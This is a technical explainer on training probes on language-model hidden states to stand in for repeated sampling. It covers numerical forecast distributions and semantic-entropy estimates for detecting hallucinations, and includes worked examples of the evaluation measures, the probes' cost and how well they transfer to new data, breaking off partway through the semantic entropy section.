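# Probes as a substitute for repeated sampling from language models: cost, and transfer to new data

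## Background: sampling, hidden states and probes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It can produce many different answers to the same prompt, and some of what people want to know about it, such as how uncertain the answer is or what number it would forecast on average, depends on the whole distribution of those answers. People usually estimate such a quantity by running the model on the same prompt many times and tallying the answers. A probe is a much smaller model that estimates the same quantity from the network's internal activations, often after one pass over the prompt. However, training the probe usually requires labels that come from the same repeated sampling.

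### From prompt to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a number tends to take several tokens. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) mainly uses Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, partly because its tokeniser makes every digit a separate token, so the model needs many steps to write a large number.

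The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. A layer has two parts. Its attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

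h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. Each layer adds to what was already there. The vector h_ℓ for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and in Llama-2-7B it holds 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of these becomes the next token, joins the text, and goes back through the network to yield the token after it, until an end marker appears. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of the separate steps, which in the notation of Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, is

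Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Autoregressive sampling means drawing each token in turn from these probabilities. The model's predictive distribution for that prompt consists of the probabilities of all the complete answers.

In one pass, the model computes only the probabilities of the next token, given the question and the answer so far. If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice question, one pass is enough to give the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so for longer answers the predictive distribution has to be estimated.

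A language model generates an answer in two phases. In the first, prefilling, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores intermediate results, and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decoding, each further token takes its own pass because it depends on the token before it. A 20-token answer thus takes one pass over the prompt and 19 more. Decoding is usually the more expensive phase, according to Xiao and Zhu. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes how serving software keeps the stored results for the beginning of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Ten answers to one prompt can therefore share one prefilling pass, but each still needs its own decoding passes. A probe mostly saves those decoding passes, so it saves little when prompts are long and answers are short.

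How the next token gets picked also matters. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws at random, and a temperature β controls how random the draw is. If the network's raw score for token i is uᵢ, then

Pr(token i) = exp(uᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/β).

A model's predictive distribution depends on its sampling settings. For example, if three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A probe trained on answers drawn at temperature 1 therefore estimates the spread at temperature 1, and should not be expected to match a system that runs at 0.5.

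### Why people sample the same prompt many times

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at temperature 1, and it gives these answers: Canberra; Canberra; It's Canberra; Sydney; Canberra; Canberra; Melbourne; The capital is Canberra; Sydney; Canberra.

Seven of the ten answers name Canberra, in one wording or another, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, so the estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A single answer could not have shown this, and a user who received only the fourth would have seen a confident "Sydney".

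In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) treat disagreement of this sort as a sign of hallucination, or made-up content. In their example, one model asked for the capital of France answers Paris every time, while another answers Naples, Rome and Berlin, which suggests hallucination. They sample ten answers per question and measure the spread by semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning. Methods of this family typically need five to ten answers per query, and Kossen and colleagues estimate the extra computation at five to ten times that of simply answering.

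Ten answers give only a rough estimate. In the Canberra example, the standard error of the estimated 0.7 is about 0.14, so the true probability could plausibly be 0.55 or 0.85. With a hundred answers, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so the computation needed grows quickly as estimates become more precise.

Another reason to sample numerical forecasts is that the average of several answers is more accurate than a single answer. Piskorz and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue short series of numbers and compared its output with the actual next value. The greedy answer had a mean squared error of 0.0668, while the mean of 100 sampled answers had an error of 0.0555, about a sixth less.

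### What a probe is and how to train one

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how researchers originally used probes. They trained a classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations, to learn what information those representations contain. Probes can also serve a more practical purpose when the user wants the prediction itself.

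The commonest probe is a logistic regression,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is a hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds the products and b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. For Llama-2-7B, such a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly seven billion in the language model, so running it takes almost no computation.

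1. Collect prompts. Kossen and colleagues took questions from four public question-answering datasets; Piskorz and colleagues generated about 66,000 artificial number series.

2. Run the language model on each prompt and store hidden states. This means choosing a layer and a token. At the last token of the prompt, one pass suffices and the model need not generate anything. At the end of an answer the hidden state may hold more information, but the model must first write that answer. Some researchers join several layers together: the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B, which Piskorz and colleagues used, give an input of 32,768 numbers.

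3. Obtain a label for each prompt, such as "high uncertainty" or "low uncertainty". This is usually the expensive step.

4. Fit w and b. For a label y of 0 or 1 the usual loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples, plus a penalty α‖w‖² on large weights; *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes it out in this form. The penalty is there because several thousand weights can otherwise fit the accidents of a small training set. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout.

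5. Test the probe on prompts that played no part in the fitting. This is easy to get wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many hidden states from each chain of written-out reasoning, and these resemble one another closely. A random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set, so the study divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four.

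Larger probes have one or more hidden layers between h and the output, so they can pick up relations that a weighted sum misses. A probe that predicts a number omits the sigmoid. All probes need access to the hidden states, so they cannot be used on a model that is available only through a service that returns text.

In interpretability research, Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned a correlate of the property instead. For someone replacing sampling with a probe, it hardly matters whether the model uses the information, as long as the estimates are accurate. Relying on a correlate does matter, because the correlation may not hold when the prompts change.

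### Two kinds of label

Step 3 determines what a probe can stand in for. One kind of label is a property of the model's own output distribution, such as its entropy, mean or 95th percentile. Researchers estimate these labels by sampling. Kossen and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, plus one greedy answer that supplied the hidden state. Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 per series. This kind of label doesn't require knowing the right answer, so any suitable prompts will do, but the labels contain the sampling error described above.

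The other kind of label records whether an answer is correct, as judged from outside the model. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference answer, and for full sentences they had GPT-4 make the comparison. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) labels each piece of generated code by whether it passes the task's unit tests. These labels take few generated tokens because one answer per prompt is enough, but they require an answer key, a test suite or a trusted grader. Although labelling needs an answer, the probe can make its prediction before the model generates one. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues record activations after the question and before the first answer token, and train a probe on them to predict whether the answer will be correct.

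The entropy and correctness labels often agree, since models tend to give varied answers to questions they get wrong. But a model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia has zero entropy and is wrong every time, while a request to name any prime number may bring ten different answers, all of them right. A probe trained on entropy approximates what sampling would have measured, so it also tends to miss consistent mistakes. A correctness probe instead predicts whether an answer is right, which repeated sampling doesn't measure directly. It may flag errors better or worse than sampling does, and counting how many samples it "replaces" makes sense only on a shared task, such as spotting wrong answers.

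Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should also be easier for a probe to predict than correctness. Entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and on labels that may be noisy. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing on data the probe was not trained on.

### Measures, and the data behind them

A probe is trained on source data and then applied to target data. A test is in-distribution when the two are alike, for example when a probe is trained on half of a set of trivia questions and tested on the other half. It is out-of-distribution when they differ, as when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues train on general trivia and test on other knowledge datasets. Transfer is how much of its performance a probe keeps on an out-of-distribution test. The distinction between the two kinds of test is one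 of degree. The shift grows from new questions in the same quiz, to questions on a new subject, to a switch from trivia to arithmetic.

Most papers on yes-or-no labels report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe meant to flag wrong answers gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

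An AUROC of 0.5 can be too low a baseline for a probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 for its probe, but prompt length alone reaches 0.657, presumably because longer task descriptions tend to go with harder tasks. The study therefore removes the linear effect of prompt length from every entry of the hidden state, to keep the probe from scoring well just by detecting length.

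AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a stated probability of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. To compute it, one groups predictions with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between stated and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size. If 100 answers have a stated 0.8 chance of being right and 60 are right, the gap is 0.2. If another 100 have a stated 0.3 chance and 30 are right, the gap is zero, and the overall error is 0.1. Calibration matters as much as ranking to anyone who acts on a fixed threshold, such as "send everything below 0.7 to a human".

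For numerical predictions, the counterpart is coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside a predicted interval. If a probe gives 90% intervals for 200 forecasts, about 180 of the values should fall inside. Coverage should be judged together with interval width, since a wide enough interval covers everything. As with the two kinds of label, the "actual values" can be either true outcomes in the world or the answers the model itself would have sampled. Piskorz and colleagues use sampled answers. On artificial series like those in training, their 90% intervals contained about 91% of these answers. On real-world series, the intervals from a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7%.

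A drop of that size connects two questions about probes: whether they use less compute than sampling, and whether they still work on other data. A probe nearly always uses less compute per prompt, but obtaining the labels to train it takes compute upfront, so the overall saving depends on how many prompts it serves. If every new dataset requires another round of sampling and fitting, the probe's owner has to repeat that upfront work each time, and the probe may never serve enough prompts on any one dataset to save compute overall.

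## Probes that read a numerical prediction from hidden states

The 67.7% coverage comes from a study in which Piskorz and colleagues tried to avoid repeated sampling for numerical forecasts. They gave Llama-2-7B short series of numbers and trained probes to predict the model's mean forecast for the next number, its median forecast, its greedy answer and seven percentiles of its forecasts. The probes use only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any digits. On artificial series like those in training, the probes come close to what 100 samples would give. On real series, the results vary widely with the training data.

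### Why one pass does not give the number

People ask language models for numerical forecasts partly because a prompt can include knowledge that is hard to build into a statistical model, for example that a price rarely falls below zero or that a sensor has a maximum reading. However, the language model answers with a string of tokens, which is a poor way to represent numbers.

A forecast whose first token is 3 may turn out to be 3, 34.7, 347 or 34,700. The order of magnitude isn't clear from the text until the decimal point or the end of the number, which comes several tokens later when each digit is a separate token. The probabilities from the first pass therefore show which digit is likely to come first, but very little about the size of the number. Leading digits are also a poor guide to how close two numbers are, since 99.8 and 100.2 start differently while 347 and 34,700 start the same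 way.

One older solution is to compute the probability of a particular number from the separate steps. Leaving aside the end marker,

p(347.2) = p(3) · p(4 | 3) · p(7 | 34) · p(. | 347) · p(2 | 347.).

Earlier methods query the model about many small bins along the number line and rescale the results to form a proper distribution. This avoids the randomness of sampling, but Piskorz and colleagues point out that it takes many sequential queries to build one distribution.

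Writing numbers token by token can be accurate, so the main objection to it is the computation it takes. Song and Bahri (2025) found in *Decoding-based Regression* that components that write a number out as a string performed as well as standard ones that output its value directly. A probe for numbers therefore has to offer similar accuracy for less computation, which is possible only if the hidden states before the first digit already contain information about how large the number will be.

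### The series and their labels

Piskorz and colleagues generated their training series from seven kinds of function, including a sine wave, a sine wave on a rising line, a product of two sine waves, and random noise. They evaluated each function at 120 points, added noise of varying strength, and stretched and shifted the result by random amounts. A setting called the scale, which was 1, 10, 1,000 or 10,000, limits these amounts. At scale 1, the stretch factor is at most 1 and the shift lies between −1 and 1, while at scale 10,000 both can reach 10,000.

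The researchers cut pieces of 3 to 40 numbers from each series and used each piece as a prompt. Llama-2-7B then generated 100 forecasts of the next number at temperature 1, plus one greedy forecast. The researchers allowed only digits, signs and the decimal point as tokens. They also used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, so at each step the model drew only from the most probable tokens that together held at least 95% of the probability. Because this excludes unlikely digits, the probes learn to predict a somewhat narrower distribution than the model's full one.

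The researchers then dropped every piece for which any of the 100 outputs was not a valid number, and every piece whose mean, median or greedy forecast exceeded the scale in absolute value. They also limited how many pieces could come from each order of magnitude, so that the probes would see small and large numbers about equally often where there were enough pieces. The final datasets contain roughly 18,000 pieces at scale 1 and 60,000 at scale 10,000. At each scale, the researchers used 80% of the pieces for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

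This preparation makes the task cleaner than a real application. The artificial test sets contain no invalid answers or forecasts far outside the expected range, but a user's series may well lead to one occasionally.

### Splitting a number into magnitude and value

An ordinary regression probe would predict the number directly and be trained to minimize the squared error. This works badly when the numbers differ greatly in size. A forecast that is 10% too high has a squared error of 250,000 if the right value is 5,000, but only 0.000004 if the right value is 0.02. Training would reduce the errors on large numbers and have almost no effect on the errors on small ones.

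Piskorz and colleagues therefore split every number y into two parts,

y = r · 10^m, with m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The exponent m is the order of magnitude, and r is a scaled value between 1 and 10 in absolute value. The paper calls a probe built on this split a magnitude-factorised probe.

The input is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layers 25 to 32, joined into one long vector. A classifier turns this vector into a probability pₖ for each exponent mₖ on a fixed list. The list starts at −3 and ends at the exponent of the scale, so at scale 10,000 it runs from −3 to 4. A regressor supplies a scaled value rₖ to go with each exponent. The probe's estimate combines the three most probable exponents:

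ŷ = Σ pₖ · rₖ · 10^(mₖ), summed over those three.

The classifier minimizes cross-entropy (−log of the probability it gives to the correct exponent), and the regressor minimizes a squared error. Each has a hidden layer of 512 units and about 17 million weights. Both are tiny compared with Llama-2-7B, but much larger and more flexible than the linear probes common elsewhere.

Suppose the model's 100 forecasts for one series have a mean of 347. Since log₁₀ 347 is 2.54, the exponent is 2 and the scaled value is 3.47. Say the classifier gives probability 0.90 to exponent 2, 0.08 to exponent 1 and 0.02 to exponent 3, and the regressor gives scaled values of 3.5, 9.6 and 1.1 for them. The three candidates are then 350, 96 and 1,100, and the estimate is

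0.90 · 350 + 0.08 · 96 + 0.02 · 1,100 = 344.7,

which is less than 1% too low.

The classifier has the most effect on large errors. If it had given 0.60 to exponent 2 and 0.40 to exponent 3, the same candidates would have produced 650, nearly twice the right answer. Confusing two exponents does less harm when the right answer is near the boundary between them. If the right answer is 100, the regressor can output 9.9 for exponent 1 and 1.0 for exponent 2. The candidates are then 99 and 100, so the prediction is close to 100 however the classifier divides its probability between them.

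The split clearly reduces error even at scale 1, where the numbers vary least in size. Compared with an ordinary network that had the same number of hidden units, Piskorz and colleagues' probe had a mean squared error 33% lower for the model's mean forecast, 42% lower for the median and 41% lower for the greedy answer. Training the ordinary network on logarithms did not make it as accurate as the probe, and for the greedy answer it made the error considerably worse. The researchers conclude that when a probe fails, the information may still be in the hidden states, and a better-designed probe might extract it.

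### Percentiles and the pinball loss

A mean says nothing about how far the model's forecasts spread. To estimate the spread, Piskorz and colleagues trained probes of the same design to predict the 2.5th, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecasts. Predicting a chosen percentile instead of an average is known as quantile regression, and its usual training objective is the pinball loss. For a sampled forecast y and a predicted percentile q at level τ (0.95 for the 95th percentile), the loss is

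L(y, q) = τ · (y − q) if y is at least q,
L(y, q) = (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q.

Suppose the probe predicts a 95th percentile of 420 for the earlier series with a mean of 347. A sample of 430 is 10 above the prediction and gives a loss of 0.95 · 10 = 9.5. A sample of 410 is 10 below it and gives a loss of only 0.05 · 10 = 0.5. At the same distance, a sample above the prediction gives 19 times as much loss as one below it, so the best prediction has few samples above it.

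A short calculation gives the exact number. Let F be the share of samples below q. Raising q by a tiny amount saves τ times that amount on every sample above q, and adds 1 − τ times that amount on every sample below. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

(1 − τ) · F − τ · (1 − F) = F − τ.

If 90 of the 100 samples lie below 420, the rate is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so a higher q would lower the loss. If 97 lie below, the rate is +0.02, so a lower q would lower the loss. The loss is lowest when exactly 95% of the samples lie below q, so the best q is the 95th percentile. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, and the best prediction is the median.

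Training compares the probe's predictions with all 100 samples for each series, so the percentiles don't have to be estimated first. This helps in the tails, where such estimates are very rough. On average, only two or three of the 100 samples fall below the true 2.5th percentile, and for any one series the number may easily be one or four.

Pairs of percentiles then give intervals. The 25th and 75th percentiles bound the 50% interval, the 5th and 95th bound the 90% interval, and the lowest and highest percentiles bound the 95% interval.

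### Accuracy on familiar series

On test pieces from the artificial datasets, the probe for Llama-2-7B predicts the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. At scale 1, its mean squared error in predicting the model's mean forecast is 0.006, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average of the series and 0.085 for repeating the last value. The probe is therefore typically off by about 0.08 (the root-mean-square error) and the series average by about 0.19, on data where the model's forecasts lie mostly between −1 and 1.

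The greedy answer is harder to predict, with an error of 0.015, probably because it can change abruptly. If the model gives nearly equal probability to two first digits, a slight change in the series can switch the first digit of the greedy answer, while the mean of the distribution hardly changes.

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other open models, training a separate probe for each. The table lists mean squared errors at scale 1, with the error from using the series average in brackets.

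| Model | Mean forecast | Median forecast | Greedy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.006 (0.035) | 0.006 (0.041) | 0.015 (0.065) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.007 (0.047) | 0.012 (0.061) | 0.016 (0.072) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 (0.048) | 0.013 (0.062) | 0.018 (0.075) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.008 (0.042) | 0.012 (0.047) | 0.020 (0.060) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.009 (0.045) | 0.013 (0.056) | 0.020 (0.069) |

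The tokenisers of the other four models do not give every digit its own token, so the method does not depend on that property of Llama-2-7B. The errors for the median with these models are about twice as large as with Llama-2-7B, but still a fifth to a quarter of those from the series average. All five models are small by current standards, with at most about eight billion parameters, so the results do not show whether the method works as well on much larger ones.

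The intervals for Llama-2-7B contain about the right share of the model's samples. Across the four scales, the 50% intervals cover between 48.2% and 52.7%, the 90% intervals between 90.5% and 91.3%, and the 95% intervals between 95.4% and 96.1%. Coverage for Llama-3-8B is similar. For Phi-3.5-mini it is a little low at the largest scale, where the 90% intervals cover 87.3%.

These coverage figures are averages over many series, and they look better than the individual percentile predictions. At scale 1, the predicted median is off by 0.05 on average, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are off by 0.40, and the outermost two by about 0.6. Coverage can still be right on average because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the intervals are so wide that they contain every sample, and the other half contain only 80%, the average is exactly the intended 90%. Some of the measured error arises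 because 100 samples give only a rough estimate of an extreme percentile. Still, the interval for any one forecast is likely to be less reliable than the coverage figures suggest.

The probe also predicts the actual next value of the series well. Its estimate of the mean forecast has an error of 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the actual mean of 100 samples, so replacing the samples with the probe raises the error by about 1%. Averaging 20 to 25 samples would give about the same error as the probe. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that the researchers fitted to each series separately, has an error of 0.0717. For greedy forecasts, the probe has a slightly lower error (0.0652) than the forecasts it was trained to predict (0.0668), perhaps because it smooths out some of the jumps.

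The way the researchers split the data may have inflated these results. They cut ten pieces at each of twelve lengths from every artificial series, so 120 overlapping pieces come from a series of only 120 points. They report 33,600 raw pieces per scale, which implies 280 underlying series. With a random split, some test pieces must be near-copies of training pieces. Accuracy on a completely new series, even from the same seven functions, could be lower. Repeating the test with all the pieces of each series on the same side of the split would measure the difference.

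### Reading a forecast or making a new one

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the model works out much of its numerical forecast while processing the prompt, and that decoding mostly writes out the result. The probes' accuracy does not prove that the hidden states already contain a finished forecast. They also contain information about the input series, and a probe with millions of weights could learn to predict the model's answer from that information. On series similar to the probe's training data, its output would look much the same as if it had read a finished forecast.

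Tests of single layers help somewhat to distinguish the two explanations. Information about the greedy answer is strongest in the last layers, and information about the mean forecast is concentrated in layer 30 of 32, as expected if the forecast takes shape shortly before the output. Information about the spread is distributed more evenly over layers 16 to 32, and combining several layers improves all the predictions, which fits either explanation.

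Other research shows that hidden states can contain more information about a series than the model's answers reveal. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) concludes that a linear probe trained on a model's hidden states classifies time series much better than the model does when prompted. The study also applies its probes to a model with random weights, to check that the results don't come from the probes alone. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that a linear probe can decode realistic time series from a language model's unchanged hidden states, even without training pairs that match states to series. *Revealing economic facts LLMs know more than they say*, a Bank of England working paper, starts from the similar hypothesis that hidden states contain some economic information about firms and regions that the models'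 answers don't reveal.

If hidden states contain information about a series that the model does not use, a probe could be computing its own forecast from that information instead of reading one the model has already made. A model with random weights would also be a useful control for numerical probes. If a probe on that model's hidden states predicted the trained model's forecasts almost as accurately as a probe on the trained model's own hidden states, most of the forecasting would be happening in the probe.

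How well a probe is likely to work on new data depends partly on whether the model or the probe does the forecasting. A probe that only reads a forecast the model has already made has a fair chance of working on any series the model forecasts. A probe that has itself learned how Llama-2-7B continues noisy sine waves is much less likely to work on birth statistics.

### Other lengths and real data

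The mildest change Piskorz and colleagues tested was in series length. They trained one probe on pieces of 3 to 40 numbers and another only on pieces of 10 to 20, then compared the two on pieces shorter than 10 and longer than 20. Both had reasonable coverage, though the second probe's was slightly further from the intended percentages, especially at the lengths furthest from its training range. This is encouraging, but the test used only scale 1, and the longest pieces were only twice as long as the longest in the restricted training set.

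For real data, the researchers took 31 collections on subjects such as airline passenger numbers and births in the United States from two public archives, Darts and Monash. They cut these into about 45,000 pieces and again had Llama-2-7B generate 100 forecasts for each. They trained quantile probes in three ways and measured how many of the model's forecasts fell inside the predicted intervals.

In the easiest test, they trained on a random 80% of the pieces and tested on the rest. The 50%, 90% and 95% intervals covered 48.8%, 88.5% and 94.3% of the forecasts, so the method works on real series when it has labelled examples of them. But the test is weak evidence about transfer, because every collection appears in both training and testing, and so do pieces of the same series.

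Next they divided the collections into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. Coverage fell to 43.4% for the 50% intervals, 82.1% for the 90% intervals and 89.4% for the 95% intervals. This test is the closest match to how someone would use a pre-trained probe, which is to train it on varied real data and then apply it to a new dataset without collecting new labels. The 90% intervals missed nearly 18% of the forecasts instead of 10%, which may be acceptable for a rough indication of uncertainty but is a problem for anyone who relies on the stated percentage.

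Finally, they trained a probe on all four artificial datasets together and applied it to the real series. Average coverage was 67.7%, so the 90% intervals missed more than three times as many forecasts as they should. Results varied widely between collections, with the probe's predicted median close to the median of the model's samples on some and far off on others.

How well a probe transfers to new data depends on more than whether its training data are real or artificial. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a study of probes for yes-or-no labels, a probe trained on real refusal samples performed near chance on all the other groups of instruction data. The artificial series used by Piskorz and colleagues may have been too uniform, because they came from seven functions. They also differed from the real series in a way that the probe's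 design makes particularly harmful.

### Numbers larger than any in training

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the poor transfer is mainly due to differences in scale. The model's forecasts for the real series range in size from about 10^−3 to 10^13. In the artificial training data, no mean, median or greedy forecast exceeds 10,000.

This difference puts a hard limit on the probe, because its list of exponents is fixed before training and ends at 4 for the largest artificial scale. Suppose Llama-2-7B forecasts about 2.5 billion for a series. The correct exponent is 9, but the classifier can only choose exponents on its list. If the probe predicts 10,000, the limit of the medians in its training data, its estimate is too low by a factor of 250,000. The regressor could in theory compensate with an enormous scaled value, but it was trained only on scaled values below 10. An interval built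 from such predictions would contain none of the model's forecasts.

A rough calculation, not from the study, shows how much of the shortfall missing exponents could explain. Suppose the probe covers none of the forecasts for series beyond its range and 88.5% of the forecasts for the rest, as in the random-split test. If s is the share of series beyond the range, overall coverage is 88.5% · (1 − s), which equals 67.7% when s is about 0.24. Missing exponents alone could therefore account for the whole shortfall if about a quarter of the real series had forecasts beyond the range. If only a twentieth did, coverage would still be about 84%, and most of the shortfall would need another explanation.

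Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many pieces lie beyond the range, and the reported span from 10^−3 to 10^13 doesn't show how many do. The test with held-out collections points to other causes as well, because those probes trained on real data with a much wider range of sizes and their coverage still fell by about six percentage points. Scale may have contributed there too, since a held-out collection could contain larger numbers than any in the other four. Reporting coverage separately for series inside and outside the training range would help distinguish the explanations.

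A user could divide each series by a suitable power of ten before putting it into the prompt, then multiply the probe's prediction by the same number, so that every series falls within the probe's range. However, this changes the language model's input, and its forecasts for "2.5, 2.6, 2.4" might not be exactly a billionth of its forecasts for the same series in full. The probe would be estimating the distribution for the rescaled prompt, which may not matter to a user who can choose the prompt's format. Someone who wants to know how uncertain the model is about an existing prompt would need to check that the two distributions agree. Piskorz and colleagues did not rescale the hidden states or the forecasts before training.

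Another option is to add more exponents to the list, but this would help only if the training data included numbers of those sizes, because the probe can't learn useful weights for a class with no training examples.

### Requirements, and a different approach

Even if a probe of this kind transferred better between datasets, it would still work with only one language model. Piskorz and colleagues note that each new architecture or tokeniser requires a new probe, and that the method is also limited by its need for activations and sampled labels. Their experiments predict only the next value of a single series, leaving forecasts several steps ahead and forecasts of several related series for future work. They see a key next step in developing a universal probe that would work with a given language model across many tasks without further training.

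*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) uses a different method to get a distribution from a language model. It adds special tokens that stand for quantiles and retrieves similar past cases along with their observed distributions. In tests on Airbnb listings and a second dataset called StackSample, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the method produced prediction intervals half as wide as those of the baselines, and its average percentage error was four points lower. It predicts distributions of real outcomes, such as prices, so its training data can come from records instead of repeated sampling. That may be the more useful target for someone who only wants a good forecast, but the method does not replace sampling for measuring how much the language model's own answers would vary.

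## Probes that predict semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how evenly a model's sampled answers divide among different meanings. It is useful for answers in words, such as Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, because they have no order and percentiles can't describe their spread as they can for numerical forecasts. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from hidden states whether this entropy is high or low. They also claim that these probes transfer better than correctness probes. If so, a probe trained without correctness labels is better for detecting wrong answers on a new dataset than one trained with them.

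### Ten answers, three meanings

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Applied directly to a model's answers, it treats "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different outcomes, so a model that only varies its wording appears uncertain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the answers by meaning first. If p_c is the probability that an answer belongs to group c, the semantic entropy is

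H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c, summed over the groups.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a discrete version, in which p_c is simply the share of sampled answers in the group. In the earlier example, seven of ten answers named Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, so

H = 0.7 · 0.357 + 0.2 · 1.609 + 0.1 · 2.303 = 0.80.

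Without grouping by meaning, the ten answers have five different wordings and the entropy is 1.36. Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings.

Kossen and colleagues also use the discrete version. Their printed formula divides each group's count by the number of groups instead of the number of answers. This must be a mistake, because the shares in the Canberra example would then add up to more than 3 instead of 1.

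Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to token probabilities. The discrete version doesn't use these probabilities, but it detects wrong answers about as well. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on five datasets, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for the two versions that differ by at most 0.013, with the discrete version scoring higher on one dataset.

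A second language model checks whether two answers mean the same thing by testing whether each entails the other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra" entails "a city in Australia", but "a city in Australia" does not entail "Canberra", because the city could be Sydney, so these two answers belong in different groups. The check includes the question because "Canberra" on its own is not a statement that could be true or false.

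The grouping algorithm takes the answers in order and compares each with one member of each existing group until it finds a match. An answer without a match starts a new group. Grouping the ten Canberra answers takes 11 comparisons, out of 45 possible pairs.

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check the entailment test. It was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Some of its failures depend on what the user cares about. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 sometimes answered with a year and sometimes with a full date in that year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the test put the answers into two groups. Ten answers split evenly this way would have an entropy of 0.69, almost as high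 as in the Canberra example, even though none of them contradicts another.

Entropy estimated from ten answers also tends to be too low, because the sample can miss rare meanings. A standard approximation of the average shortfall is (K − 1)/(2N) for K meanings and N answers, which is 0.1 for three meanings and ten answers. A probe's training labels contain all these errors.

Sampled semantic entropy is a fairly good detector of wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a correctness probe on the final hidden state. The correctness probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Sampled semantic entropy is much weaker when the model repeats the same mistake every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026)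 reports an AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

### Turning entropy into a label

Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. To make the entropies within each class as similar as possible, they chose the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances between each entropy and the mean of its class.

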